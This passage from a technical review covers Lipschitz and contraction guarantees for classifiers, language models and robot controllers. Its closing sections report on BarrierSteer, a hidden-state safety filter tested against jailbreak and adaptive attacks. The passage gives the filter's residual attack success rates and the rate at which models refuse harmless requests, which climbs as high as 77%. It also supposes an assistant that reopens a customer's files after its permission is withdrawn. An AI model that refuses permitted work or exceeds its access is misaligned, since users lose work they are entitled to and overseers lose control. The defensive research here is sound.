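| Threshold | Correct decisions | Correct and certified at radius 0.5 | Harmful requests missed |
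|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 0 of 20 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 90% | 10 of 20 |

A developer who maximizes certified accuracy at radius 0.5 would choose the threshold of 1.5 and miss half the harmful requests. No detector can avoid this choice, because requests with different correct labels lie only 0.2 apart.

The training loss determines which kind of detector developers get. Classifiers usually learn by cross-entropy, which turns scores into probabilities and penalizes low confidence in the correct label. If two groups of requests are 0.2 apart, a 1-Lipschitz detector can give them scores of at most 0.1 and −0.1. The standard formula turns a score of 0.1 into a probability of 52%, so a detector that makes no mistakes still assigns probabilities close to 50%. Widening the margins on easy cases then reduces the loss more than getting hard cases right.

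Béthune and colleagues correct this by multiplying the scores by a constant τ inside the loss. With τ = 100, the same score of 0.1 becomes a probability of 99.995%. Training approaches the most accurate classifier as τ grows, and the classifier with the largest average certified margin as τ falls toward zero. On some data, that large-margin classifier is hardly better than guessing, even though the two classes never overlap. They argue that the usual setting, τ = 1, partly explains why Lipschitz networks are seen as inaccurate.

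Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, confirmed that the loss makes a large difference. They trained one Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten categories. It reached 93.2% accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another, but they could not obtain both results in the same network.

### Why robust classifiers need more data

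People recognize photographs accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes, so accuracy and robustness must be compatible for this task. Prach and Lampert argue that robust classifiers fall short mainly because they need far more training data.

They prove that the difference can be extreme. In their construction, each example has many large features, equal to +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature and always be right. A robust classifier can't, because an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change, so it has to learn the arbitrary rule by which the large features determine the label. With a million training examples, the construction uses 26 large features, which have about 67 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.5% of them, and on the rest any learning method does no better than chance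 on average. Its average robust accuracy is therefore below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

Real photographs have some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. Removing the first 512 components left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network classified about 85% of the images correctly. When they added back the first 16 components, an ordinary network reached 86%, while robust accuracy was 35%. Much of what ordinary classifiers rely on evidently varies too little for a robust classifier to use.

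Lipschitz networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, one of them with certificates at a radius of 1, so lack of capacity does not explain the shortfall. This robustness did not carry over to new images. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while more computation alone helped much less.

### Certified accuracy on photographs

*LipNeXt* reports the best current results for Lipschitz-bounded image classifiers on most of the standard tests. Its network is designed around the argument about gradients, so almost every operation preserves length. The weight matrices are orthogonal, and the activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The network combines neighboring parts of an image by shifting some of the numbers by one position, because shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the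 only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances.

The certified radii are Euclidean distances between images whose color values run from 0 to 1. A radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, allows an attacker to change one color value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps. An attacker who spreads the same distance evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can change each color value by only about two thirds of a step.

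The table below shows how results have developed on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each pair of figures gives ordinary accuracy and then certified robust accuracy, in percent. None of the models trained on artificially generated images, and each LipNeXt row covers two models, one trained for each radius.

| Model | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
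| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | 45.6, 35.0 | 18.8, 14.2 |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | 49.3, 37.6 | not reported |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | 55.9, 40.3 | 40.2, 21.1 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | 57.0, 41.2 | 41.0, 22.4 |

In the largest LipNeXt models, training for a wider margin, with a radius of 1 instead of 36/255, lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0% at the same model size. Unconstrained classifiers reach much higher ordinary accuracy. CoCa, which Google researchers published in 2022, reached 91.0% on ImageNet. It had first trained on billions of other images, so the Lipschitz bound does not account for the whole difference.

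On CIFAR-10 the gap is much smaller. A LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters, trained with additional generated images, reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy, while the best unconstrained models exceed 99%. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, but fell to 68.6% at twice that radius and 55.8% at three times.

The gap is closing, but more slowly for certified accuracy than for ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model is about 40 times as large as LiResNet. Its ordinary accuracy is 11.4 percentage points higher, and its certified accuracy at the smaller radius is 6.2 points higher. Going from one to two billion parameters added only 0.9 points to LipNeXt's certified accuracy. BRONet trained with generated images had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy, only half a point below the best LipNeXt result.

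A larger network can even have lower certified accuracy when data are scarce. Without generated images, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt raised its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at the largest radius from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images fixes this at first, but Brau and colleagues doubt that developers can keep adding more indefinitely. They cite a forecast for accuracy under attack without certificates. That work measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate, so its figures aren't comparable with those above. The record is 74%, and the forecast levels off at about 90%. Approaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record took.

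Progress on training speed has been clearer. Earlier methods repeatedly converted unconstrained weights into orthogonal ones or estimated spectral norms. LipNeXt updates orthogonal matrices directly and corrects small rounding errors after each pass through the data. Its largest model is 23 times the size of BRONet, but a pass through ImageNet takes only 1.7 times as long on the same hardware.

### What a small bound costs a language model

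Lipschitz-bounded language models are much less developed. Newhouse and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on the bound by capping the norms of all weight matrices at different levels, adjusted for each matrix's shape. They measured accuracy as the share of tokens in internet text that the model predicts correctly.

| Cap on weight norms | Proven Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
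|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 lost almost half of the standard model's accuracy. The model that matched the standard model's accuracy needed four times as much text.

The last two bounds in the table are enormous even though Newhouse and colleagues changed the skip connections to limit growth. In a network with N layers, each new state is a weighted average, with weight (N − 1)/N on the old state and 1/N on the block's output. If every block has a bound of 1, so does the whole network. But a block with two matrices of norm 16 can stretch a vector 256-fold. In a network of 12 such blocks, each layer has a bound of 11/12 + 256/12, or about 22, and all 12 together have a bound of about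 10¹⁶. Attention pushes the bound much higher because its sensitivity also grows with the size of the activations it receives.

A low Lipschitz bound does not by itself make a model less accurate. Dividing the final scores of the most accurate capped model by 10²⁶³ would give it a bound of 10 as well, without changing which token it ranks first. But its margins would become tiny and its probabilities nearly equal. A useful certificate requires both small norms in every layer and large differences between the final scores, and no one has yet achieved both in an accurate language model of this size.

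Small Lipschitz bounds work on simpler tasks. A three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text better than a published standard model with twice as many layers, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the standard model may have been poorly tuned. They also trained two simple image classifiers, both to about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The classifier with a bound of 15.2 withstood larger attacks than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

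### Norm limits in large-scale training

A bound too large to certify anything can still come with practical benefits. The capped language models could be trained without layer normalization or the other usual stabilizers, but training broke down when Newhouse and colleagues removed the caps from the same design. The capped models' small activations may also make them easier to run at low precision. One common 8-bit number format reaches only 448, so it can represent an activation of 160 but not one of 148,480 unless the system rescales it.

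*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* cites similar evidence from LipsFormer, whose developers found that Lipschitz continuity mattered more for stable training than layer normalization or gradually increasing the learning rate. However, the LipsFormer design reached only 30.1% in the comparison on internet text. Brau and colleagues consider it an open question whether trainable networks need the Lipschitz property.

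The training algorithm affects how easily developers can limit weight norms. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, changes each weight matrix by a step whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. Ordinary weight decay multiplies the matrix by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the decay strength. Together, they take a matrix of norm w to one of norm at most (1 − ηλ)w + η. A norm that starts below 1/λ therefore never exceeds 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1. Adam's steps have no such limit. In 2,400 training runs on small image and text models, Muon consistently achieved both a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound than Adam.

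Developers of very large models often limit only the part of the network that causes trouble. Each attention score multiplies two vectors, the query and the key, which come from separate weight matrices. If every weight in both matrices doubles, the score quadruples, and attention can suddenly concentrate on a single token. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, trained a trillion-parameter model with a method called MuonClip. According to Newhouse and colleagues, MuonClip constrains the query and key weights directly. This limits attention scores but does not give the whole model a small Lipschitz bound.

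The Chinese company DeepSeek applies a norm limit to skip connections. In an earlier design called hyper-connections, several parallel streams carry information past each block, and a learned matrix mixes them at every layer. Small amplifications multiply from layer to layer, and *mHC* (2025) reports that the total amplification reached nearly 3,000-fold in this design.

DeepSeek's method makes each mixing matrix doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix is a weighted average of reorderings of the streams. Reordering preserves length, so the average cannot increase it, and the spectral norm is at most 1, as *cmHC* (2026) notes. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the limit holds at any depth. The program produces each matrix by starting with positive numbers and alternately rescaling the rows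 and columns. It stops after 20 rounds, which leaves small errors, and the largest amplification *mHC* measured across the layers was about 1.6.

This limit may also restrict what the network can represent. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) finds that DeepSeek's method and two variants of it stabilize training, but that their mixing matrices collapse toward the identity, which leaves the streams unmixed. This is likely because averaging erases differences. If a matrix gives each of two streams 90% of its own value and 10% of the other's, then starting values of 10 and 0 become about 5.06 and 4.94 after 20 layers. The only doubly stochastic matrices that preserve all differences are reorderings, and the identity is the simplest of these. The same paper reports that the remaining errors in DeepSeek's method accumulate as networks get deeper. The paper's own method, which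 limits the spectral norm more directly, kept training stable without the collapse.

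## What do stable and contracting controllers give up?

A controller repeatedly measures the state of a machine, such as a drone's position and speed, and chooses the next command. Like any network with a Lipschitz bound, a contracting controller may be less accurate on a single input. It also loses long-term memory, because contraction erases differences between past states.

### One bit of memory

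Once two runs of a contracting system receive the same inputs, their states soon become practically equal, whatever happened earlier. The system therefore cannot have two lasting states under the same inputs, because the gap between them would never shrink.

The rule x(t+1) = tanh(w·x(t)) shows the difference. The function tanh is S-shaped, keeps x between −1 and 1, and is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1.

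| Step | w = 0.9, start at 1 | w = 2, start at 0.1 | w = 2, start at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

With w = 0.9, the rule is a contraction. After 20 steps, at most 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 of the starting value remains, and the actual fraction is 0.06. With w = 2, every positive start leads to about 0.96 and every negative start to about −0.96, so the state stores one bit indefinitely.

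The second system is not contracting, since it pushes nearby states apart around zero, but its memory is still robust. Near 0.96, each step shrinks the gap between two states to about 17% of its size. If we add an input u, making the rule tanh(2x + u), inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 cannot push the state from 0.96 to below 0.80, however long they last. A single input of −3 takes it to about −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96.

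Now suppose the state records whether an assistant may read a customer's files, with positive values meaning yes. With w = 2, one clear message withdrawing permission has a lasting effect, but with w = 0.9 the effect fades within a few dozen steps. The assistant will then open the files again if its other inputs favor access, unless someone repeats the withdrawal.

Developers can work around this in two ways. They can make "no access" the state to which the system returns, so that permissions also fade and users have to keep renewing the ones they want to give. Or they can store the permission in a separate record and feed it to the network at every step. The network can then be contracting, but the network and the record together are not, because the record can stay in either of two states indefinitely. A language model that rereads the withdrawal in its context at every step relies on such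 a record, and loses it if the message drops out of the context.

Slower contraction gives a controller longer memory but weaker protection against disturbances. If each step multiplies gaps by 0.9, a gap of 2 falls to 0.05 in about 35 steps. With a factor of 0.999, it takes about 3,700 steps. Raising the factor from 0.9 to 0.999 also raises the limit on the effect of a steady disturbance, from 10 times the disturbance to 1,000 times.

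### Do practical tasks need long memory?

Networks that are free to store information for a long time often fail to learn to do so. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) describes a trade-off between learning efficiently by gradient descent and retaining information for long periods. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* (El Hihi and Bengio) explains why. To store information reliably, a network's state has to stay near a stable point, where each step shrinks small changes. The training signal from an early input is multiplied by the same shrinking factors, so it fades too. In the example with w = 2, the factor is 0.17 per step, so after 20 steps the signal is about 10⁻¹⁶ of its original size. The network holds the bit perfectly, but the remaining signal provides almost no information about which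 early message it should have stored.

El Hihi and Bengio tested networks on a task that requires one bit of memory. The first three inputs identified one of two classes, and the rest were random noise. At the end, after up to 100 steps, the network had to name the class. Networks in which some units changed more slowly than others made fewer errors, because information and training signals passed through fewer steps.

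If ordinary networks rarely learn long memory, giving it up may make little difference. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, tested this on recurrent networks, which update an internal state with each new input. They used plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, which add gates that control what the network keeps. They trained each kind both without constraints and with weight limits that guarantee contraction.

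| Task and measure | Plain: free, stable | LSTM: free, stable |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting music (error, lower is better) | 8.9, 8.9 | 8.5, 8.5 |
| Labeling words in travel requests (F1 score, higher is better) | 94.7, 94.7 | 95.1, 94.6 |
| Predicting words (perplexity, lower is better) | 146.7, 143.5 | 95.7, 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (bits, lower is better) | 1.8, 1.9 | 1.4, 1.9 |

Enforcing stability had almost no effect on the plain network's performance, but it made the LSTM clearly worse at predicting text. Miller and Hardt argue that the LSTM result overstates the harm, because their conditions for the LSTM are stricter than contraction requires and they did not retune the training settings for the stable versions. They also searched for pairs of internal states that the unconstrained LSTM would keep apart on real text. Even the worst pairs they found moved closer together over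 about 80 characters, or about 100 words in the word-level model.

They also prove how short a stable model's memory is. If each step shrinks gaps by a factor λ, each input has length at most B, and the state changes by at most L per unit of input, then the last k inputs determine the state to within ε when

k ≥ log(LB/((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ).

With λ = 0.9, L = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, 66 inputs are enough. Miller and Hardt point out that when a stable and an unstable model do equally well, either the task does not need long memory or the unstable model does not have it. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore no evidence that a stable model could keep track of the fact that a permission was withdrawn 1,000 steps ago.

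### Building contraction into a flexible model

Engineers often want the effects of past inputs on a model to fade. A drone's controller, for example, should recover from a gust of wind. A learned model of a stable machine can also be unstable if nothing in training prevents it. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) introduces a family of models that are contracting whatever weights training produces.

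Revay and colleagues let the training algorithm adjust unrestricted numbers and then compute the weights from them. In one dimension, for example, a weight computed as a = θ/√(1 + θ²) lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every number θ, so the rule x(t+1) = ax(t) always contracts. For larger models, they start from an arbitrary matrix X and form XᵀX + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. This matrix is always positive definite, as the proof of contraction requires, and they compute the model's weights from its blocks. Standard training algorithms then work without further constraints.

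The family contains every stable linear system, every ordinary feedforward network and all the previously known sets of contracting recurrent networks that Revay and colleagues considered. They also prove that every model in it has a finite Lipschitz bound from input sequence to output sequence, and a variant lets developers choose that bound in advance. But because every model in the family is contracting, none can store a bit indefinitely, however large it is.

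### Suppressing some disturbances amplifies others

Many feedback controllers face another limit, which the American engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945. Let S(ω) be the size of a machine's response to a disturbance of frequency ω with feedback, divided by the size of its response without feedback. A value of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the effect, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the effect. Under the conditions below,

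∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. If feedback reduces the response at some frequencies, it must therefore increase it at others.

The result holds if the system is linear, its rules do not change over time, and the feedback loop is stable. The machine and controller must also have no unstable motions when the loop is open, and their combined response must fall at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. If the machine is unstable by itself, the integral equals π times the sum of the growth rates of its unstable motions, so amplification must outweigh suppression.

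Take a mass of 1 kg that slides with some friction, and a controller that pushes it back with a force of k times its displacement. With a friction coefficient of 1, S(ω) takes these values:

| Frequency (radians per second) | k = 1 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 10.05 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The stronger controller almost eliminates slow disturbances but makes vibrations at 10 radians per second ten times as large. Both loops contract at the same rate, 0.5, if we weight position and speed suitably, so the rate alone does not show this amplification. The amplification shows up in the weights, which are much more uneven for k = 100 and so make the error ball larger.

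A standing humanoid robot is unstable without feedback. If we treat it as an upside-down pendulum one meter tall, its tilt initially grows at a rate of about 3.1 per second, and Bode's sensitivity integral is about 9.8. Suppose its motors are too slow for feedback to change the response above 30 radians per second. Feedback must then amplify disturbances below that frequency by about 39% on average (geometric mean).

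For nonlinear controllers, including most learned ones, the formula applies only approximately, near states where a linear model is accurate. Amplification is harmless at frequencies where no disturbances occur, so an engineer whose controller has handled slow gusts of wind well still needs to check for faster vibrations.

### Agile drones

Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, added a recurrent equilibrium network to a conventional drone controller. The combined controller works as follows:

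1. A model of the drone predicts its current state from its last state and command.
2. The controller subtracts this prediction from the measured state.
3. The network converts the difference, together with the planned path, into a correction.
4. The drone adds this correction to the conventional command.

If the model is exact, the difference in step 2 equals the outside disturbance. It does not depend on the network's earlier corrections, so the network cannot set off a growing oscillation. Pries and Ryll prove that the drone with its controller is then contracting and its tracking error stays bounded. The proof assumes that disturbances are bounded and that the conventional controller is contracting by itself.

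An inexact model creates a feedback loop through the network. Suppose the true rule is x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + u(t) + d(t), where u is the correction and d the disturbance, but the model uses 0.5 instead of 0.6. The difference between the actual and predicted states is then d plus 0.1 times the previous state. A network that multiplies this difference by −15 would be safe with an exact model, but here it makes oscillations grow by about 22% per step. If the network's Lipschitz constant is below 4, no linear correction based on the latest difference can destabilize this system. Pries and Ryll likewise note that the network needs a Lipschitz bound when the model is inexact. The bound is useful here because engineers can measure the model's error and calculate how much sensitivity they can allow.

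Simulations compared the new controller with the conventional one and with predictive control, which repeatedly computes the best commands for the next second.

| Simulated test | Conventional | Predictive | With network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rate under a 15-newton push | 7% | 27% | 3% |
| Position error under the same push | 0.65 m | 0.71 m | 0.34 m |
| Error on a horizontal loop beyond the motors' limits | 2.39 m | 1.77 m | 1.42 m |
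| Error on a vertical loop beyond the limits | 5.47 m | 1.06 m | 1.19 m |
| Error on a figure eight beyond the limits | 2.04 m | 0.84 m | 1.13 m |

The new controller best handled a push of 15 newtons, which is about twice the drone's weight. However, it had trained with pushes of up to 20 newtons, and each crash rate comes from only 30 paths. On paths that the motors could not follow exactly, predictive control was more accurate in two cases out of three, but it took about 3 milliseconds to compute each command, compared with 0.6 for the new controller.

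The new controller still crashed once in the 30 flights with the strong push. This does not contradict the theorem. The proof assumes that a conventional controller is contracting in every state and under every push, which is impossible with real motors because their thrust is limited. Also, even a bounded error can be larger than the drone's height above the ground.

### Contraction as a training goal

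Reinforcement learning can produce more agile movement than hand-designed controllers, but it normally comes without a proof of stability. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025) built contraction into the reward in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*. One network learns a contraction metric M, the matrix that weights distances, and a second learns to control the robot. The reward is 1/(1 + eᵀMe), where e is the gap between the robot's state and its planned path, so the reward is highest when the gap is zero.

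They prove that the best possible controller for this reward always brings the robot to its path, provided that some contracting controller exists. A short argument shows why. Let the cost c be 1 minus the reward, and suppose the contracting controller multiplies c by at most ρ at each step. Its total future cost, with discount factor γ, is then at most c/(1 − γρ). The best controller's total V cannot be higher, so c ≥ (1 − γρ)V. After one step the remaining total is V′ = (V − c)/γ, and therefore

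V′ ≤ (V − (1 − γρ)V)/γ = ρV.

The remaining cost shrinks by at least the factor ρ at every step, so the gap goes to zero.

However, the gap may first grow if a temporary detour lowers the total cost. A second theorem rules this out only if γ is below e^(2rΔ) − 1, where r is the rate at which the contracting controller reduces the cost and Δ is the time between commands. For a robot that acts ten times per second, with r at most 0.5 (the target contraction rate in the experiments), γ would have to be below about 0.11, but the experiments used 0.99.

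Both theorems concern the exact optimum, which training only approximates, so the evidence for the trained controllers is experimental. The results, measured mainly by the tracking error accumulated over a whole path, were mixed. On a simplified aircraft that moves in a vertical plane, the new method scored 7.5, compared with 12.7 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 29.6 for a method that enforces the contraction condition at individual states. On a simulated car, the new method matched the state-by-state method (1.07 and 1.06), and on a quadrotor it scored 5.6, within the margin of error of a classical controller's 5.7. The new method's advantage was larger when the learned model of the machine came from limited data, with an error on the car of 1.5, compared with 10.8 for the state-by-state method.

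*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a four-legged robot. It added a penalty for violating the contraction condition to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used spectral normalization on both the control network and the network that learns the metric. The robot had to do a handstand on a moving platform and stay within 0.8 meters of its starting point. In hardware tests it stayed within this limit, even in winds of up to 9.6 meters per second that were not part of its training, while robots trained with three other methods went beyond the limit.

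The reported failure rates are inconsistent. The text gives an average of 10% for the new method and 89% for ordinary PPO, while the table gives 0% and 99% over 2,500 trials. Both versions show a large improvement.

The certificate is much weaker than these results. Zinage and colleagues state that it covers only the region of states the robot explored in training, and they assume the robot never leaves that region. The proof also contains a sign error. It sums upper bounds on the terms that could prevent contraction, then subtracts the desired rate α where the contraction condition requires adding it. As printed, the theorem would certify the system dx/dt = x as contracting at rate 3, even though the gaps between its trajectories grow exponentially. With the correct sign, the sum can never be negative, so this bound cannot certify any system. The printed theorem therefore does not prove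 that the penalty made the robot steadier, though it may well have.

### Smoother walking

*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, which studies a 1.8-meter, 100-kilogram robot, limits only the controller. Controllers trained in simulation often make real robots shake because simulated motors can change their force instantly and real ones cannot. The paper applies spectral normalization to every layer of the controller and multiplies the last layer by 0.2, so the average command changes by at most 0.2 per unit of change in the robot's measurements.

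The limit does not guarantee that the robot stays upright, since a controller that always sends the same command also meets it. But on the real robot, the normalized controller walked without visible vibration, while an unconstrained one shook and failed to walk. The limit reduced accuracy, measured as the squared difference between the commanded and actual velocity.

| Test on the real robot | Penalty on abrupt movement | Penalty on steep gradients | Spectral normalization |
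|---|---|---|---|
| Walking forward | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Turning | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Both together | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.055 |

The normalized controller followed commands least accurately in all three tests. Simulation had shown little of this loss in accuracy. There, the controller's error was only slightly higher than the unconstrained controller's (0.0039 and 0.0037), while its motor forces changed only about a third as much from one step to the next (9.3 and 27.4). Training it took 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 19 for the gradient penalty. When the limit's final factor was 1.0, the movements became jerky, and when it was 0.1, the robot did not learn to walk.

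### When the dangerous states are known

Engineers can use a bound on a drone's or robot's state because they know which states are dangerous and can measure how far the machine is from them. For the handstand, the danger begins 0.8 meters from the starting point. Suppose a valid proof gives a contraction rate of 0.5 per second, and disturbances push the state by at most 0.1 meters per second. If the largest weight in the metric is four times the smallest, the error ball has a radius of √4 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.4 meters, so a robot that starts in position stays inside the 0.8-meter circle. If the weights differ by a factor of 100, as the limits in Cho and colleagues' experiments allow, the radius is 2 meters, and the proof does not rule out a fall.

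This calculation requires a state that includes the robot's position, a known limit on disturbances, and a boundary that someone can mark on the floor. For an assistant with access to files, the corresponding boundary separates internal states that lead it to open a file without permission from those that do not. Developers cannot physically measure that boundary, and knowing that the assistant's internal state contracts does not tell them where it is.

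## Do guarantees aimed at safety itself do better?

Control engineers treat stability and safety as separate requirements. Stability concerns where a system ends up, while safety concerns every state it passes through.

Suppose a chemical reactor cools from 200°C toward 20°C, and the difference between temperatures from any two starting points would shrink at the same exponential rate. The cooling is contracting, but if the mixture can ignite between 90°C and 110°C, the reactor passes through that dangerous range as it cools. A thermostat that lets a greenhouse drift between 18°C and 22°C indefinitely keeps the plants safe even though the temperature never settles.

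A controller may need to be both stable and safe. *Safe Sliding Mode Controllers for Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2024) presents controllers meant to keep a machine inside a safe set and bring it to rest. The method has to assume that some command does both at once, which is impossible if the resting point is itself unsafe.

### Forward invariance and the barrier condition

*On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) calls a system safe if no trajectory from a chosen set of starting states enters an unsafe state. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. In the reactor, the temperatures from 20°C up to 90°C form a forward-invariant set, since a reactor at 60°C only cools. The set of all temperatures outside the danger zone is not forward invariant, because a reactor at 150°C soon cools into the zone.

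A stability proof can establish safety if it shows that the safe set as a whole is stable, rather than a resting point. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that an asymptotically stable set, which attracts nearby trajectories, is always forward invariant, meaning that trajectories already inside it stay there.

Engineers usually prove forward invariance with a barrier function h, which is non-negative exactly on the safe states. The controller must choose commands that satisfy

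dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. The safety value h may fall, but only slowly when it is already small. To see why this is enough, multiply h by e^(αt). The slope of the product is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never falls, and

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

If h starts at zero or above, it stays there.

For a cart moving along a track toward a wall, h could be its distance from the wall in meters. With α = 0.5, the cart may approach at up to 5 meters per second from 10 meters away, at up to 0.5 from 1 meter away, and not at all once it touches the wall. If it starts 10 meters away and always moves at the limit, it is 7 centimeters from the wall after ten seconds and never reaches it.

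The controller can otherwise pursue any goal. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes a safety filter that changes each command as little as the barrier condition allows. At 10 meters, the filter does not change a command to approach at 3 meters per second, but it reduces a command of 8 meters per second to 5.

The example assumes that the cart can change its speed instantly. A real cart has inertia, so it needs a stopping distance of v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. At 6 meters per second, with a deceleration of 2 meters per second squared, it needs 9 meters. If it is 5 meters from the wall at that speed, h is positive but a crash is certain. A valid barrier function has to classify such states as unsafe.

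Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that published safety claims often skip this step. Anyone can write down a candidate barrier function, but the theorem applies only if, in every state of the claimed safe set, some permitted command satisfies the condition. Researchers who assume that such a command always exists are assuming the safety they set out to prove. Kim also warns against demonstrations on machines that stand still unless commanded to move, because such a machine can stay safe by doing nothing. Successful trials don't prove that the condition holds either, since a system that succeeds in a million trials can fail in the next one.

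### BarrierSteer: a learned barrier inside a language model

Nobody can write down which of a chatbot's internal states are safe, so BarrierSteer, the method in *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), learns the barrier from examples. It works on hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each layer for each token.

1. The researchers collect a model's answers to harmful requests, including requests disguised by known attacks. An AI classifier labels each whole answer safe or unsafe.
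2. They record the hidden state at layer 20 for every token of each answer and give it the answer's label. This produces about 2.75 million labeled states per model.
3. They train four small neural networks, each of which turns a hidden state into a number. Training pushes all four numbers to zero or above for safe states and at least one of them below zero for unsafe states.
4. While the model writes, BarrierSteer checks the hidden state at each token. If all the numbers are non-negative, it changes nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition.

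Suppose the hidden state is a single number z, and the barrier function is z itself. The state was 0.5 at the last token and is now −1, a move of −1.5. BarrierSteer replaces this move with the closest one that is at least −αz. With α = 0.1 and z = −1, the new move is 0.1, so the corrected state is 0.6. In a real hidden state, the correction acts only along the direction in which the barrier rises fastest.

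A correction doesn't always reach the safe side. If z was −1 at the last token and is now −2, the correction must raise it to at least 0.2 above the last token's value. The smallest permitted correction leaves z at −0.8, which is better than before but still unsafe. Tran and colleagues confirm that a single step need not bring the state into the safe set.

The labels are also rough, because every token in a dangerous answer counts as unsafe, even if the answer opens with a harmless sentence. The barrier therefore learns to recognize states that tend to occur in answers the classifier flags as dangerous, which is not quite the same as recognizing harmful content.

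### How well BarrierSteer works

The tests covered four open models and ten attacks. Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on data from nine of the attacks, but tested those attacks on 80 kinds of harmful request that the barriers had not seen. The nine include prompts written by people, prompts that rely on persuasion, and prompts optimized by an algorithm. The barriers were not trained on the tenth attack, which is adaptive, meaning it searches for prompts that work while the defense is running. Each cell gives the percentage without BarrierSteer, then the percentage with it.

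| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 19.5, 0.0 | 70.0, 53.0 | 28.0, 32.0 | 74.2, 73.7 |
| Ministral, 8B | 51.2, 0.8 | 74.0, 19.6 | 20.4, 21.0 | 64.2, 62.6 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 6.1, 1.3 | 72.0, 1.6 | 41.6, 43.4 | 20.9, 20.9 |
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 23.9, 0.7 | 62.0, 24.8 | 27.6, 29.4 | 24.9, 13.0 |

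BarrierSteer nearly eliminated the known attacks, and scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. It also beat SaP, an earlier method with flat boundaries, against which the adaptive attack succeeded 63% to 76% of the time. Answering a set of requests took 39 seconds with BarrierSteer, compared with 35 for the undefended model and 102 with SaP.

The adaptive attack still succeeded against Gemma more than half the time, and its success rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across training runs. Qwen2 lost about half its mathematical ability, even when the correction was ten times weaker.

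An average over several runs can hide a much weaker result in one of them. Tran and colleagues report that, with BarrierSteer, one attack on Ministral had a mean success rate of 6.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.5. These numbers are possible only if the attack always failed in four runs and succeeded about 32% of the time in the fifth. Without BarrierSteer, the attack succeeded about 59% of the time, so in the fifth run the defense prevented less than half of the successes.

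The strength of the correction, α, matters a great deal. The text gives α = 0.01 for the main results, but the detailed tables show that the figures for every model except Qwen2 come from α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time against Ministral and 73% against Gemma, slightly more often than with no defense. Raising α to 1 cut the attack's success against Qwen2 to 2.7% but made the model refuse 77% of harmless requests.

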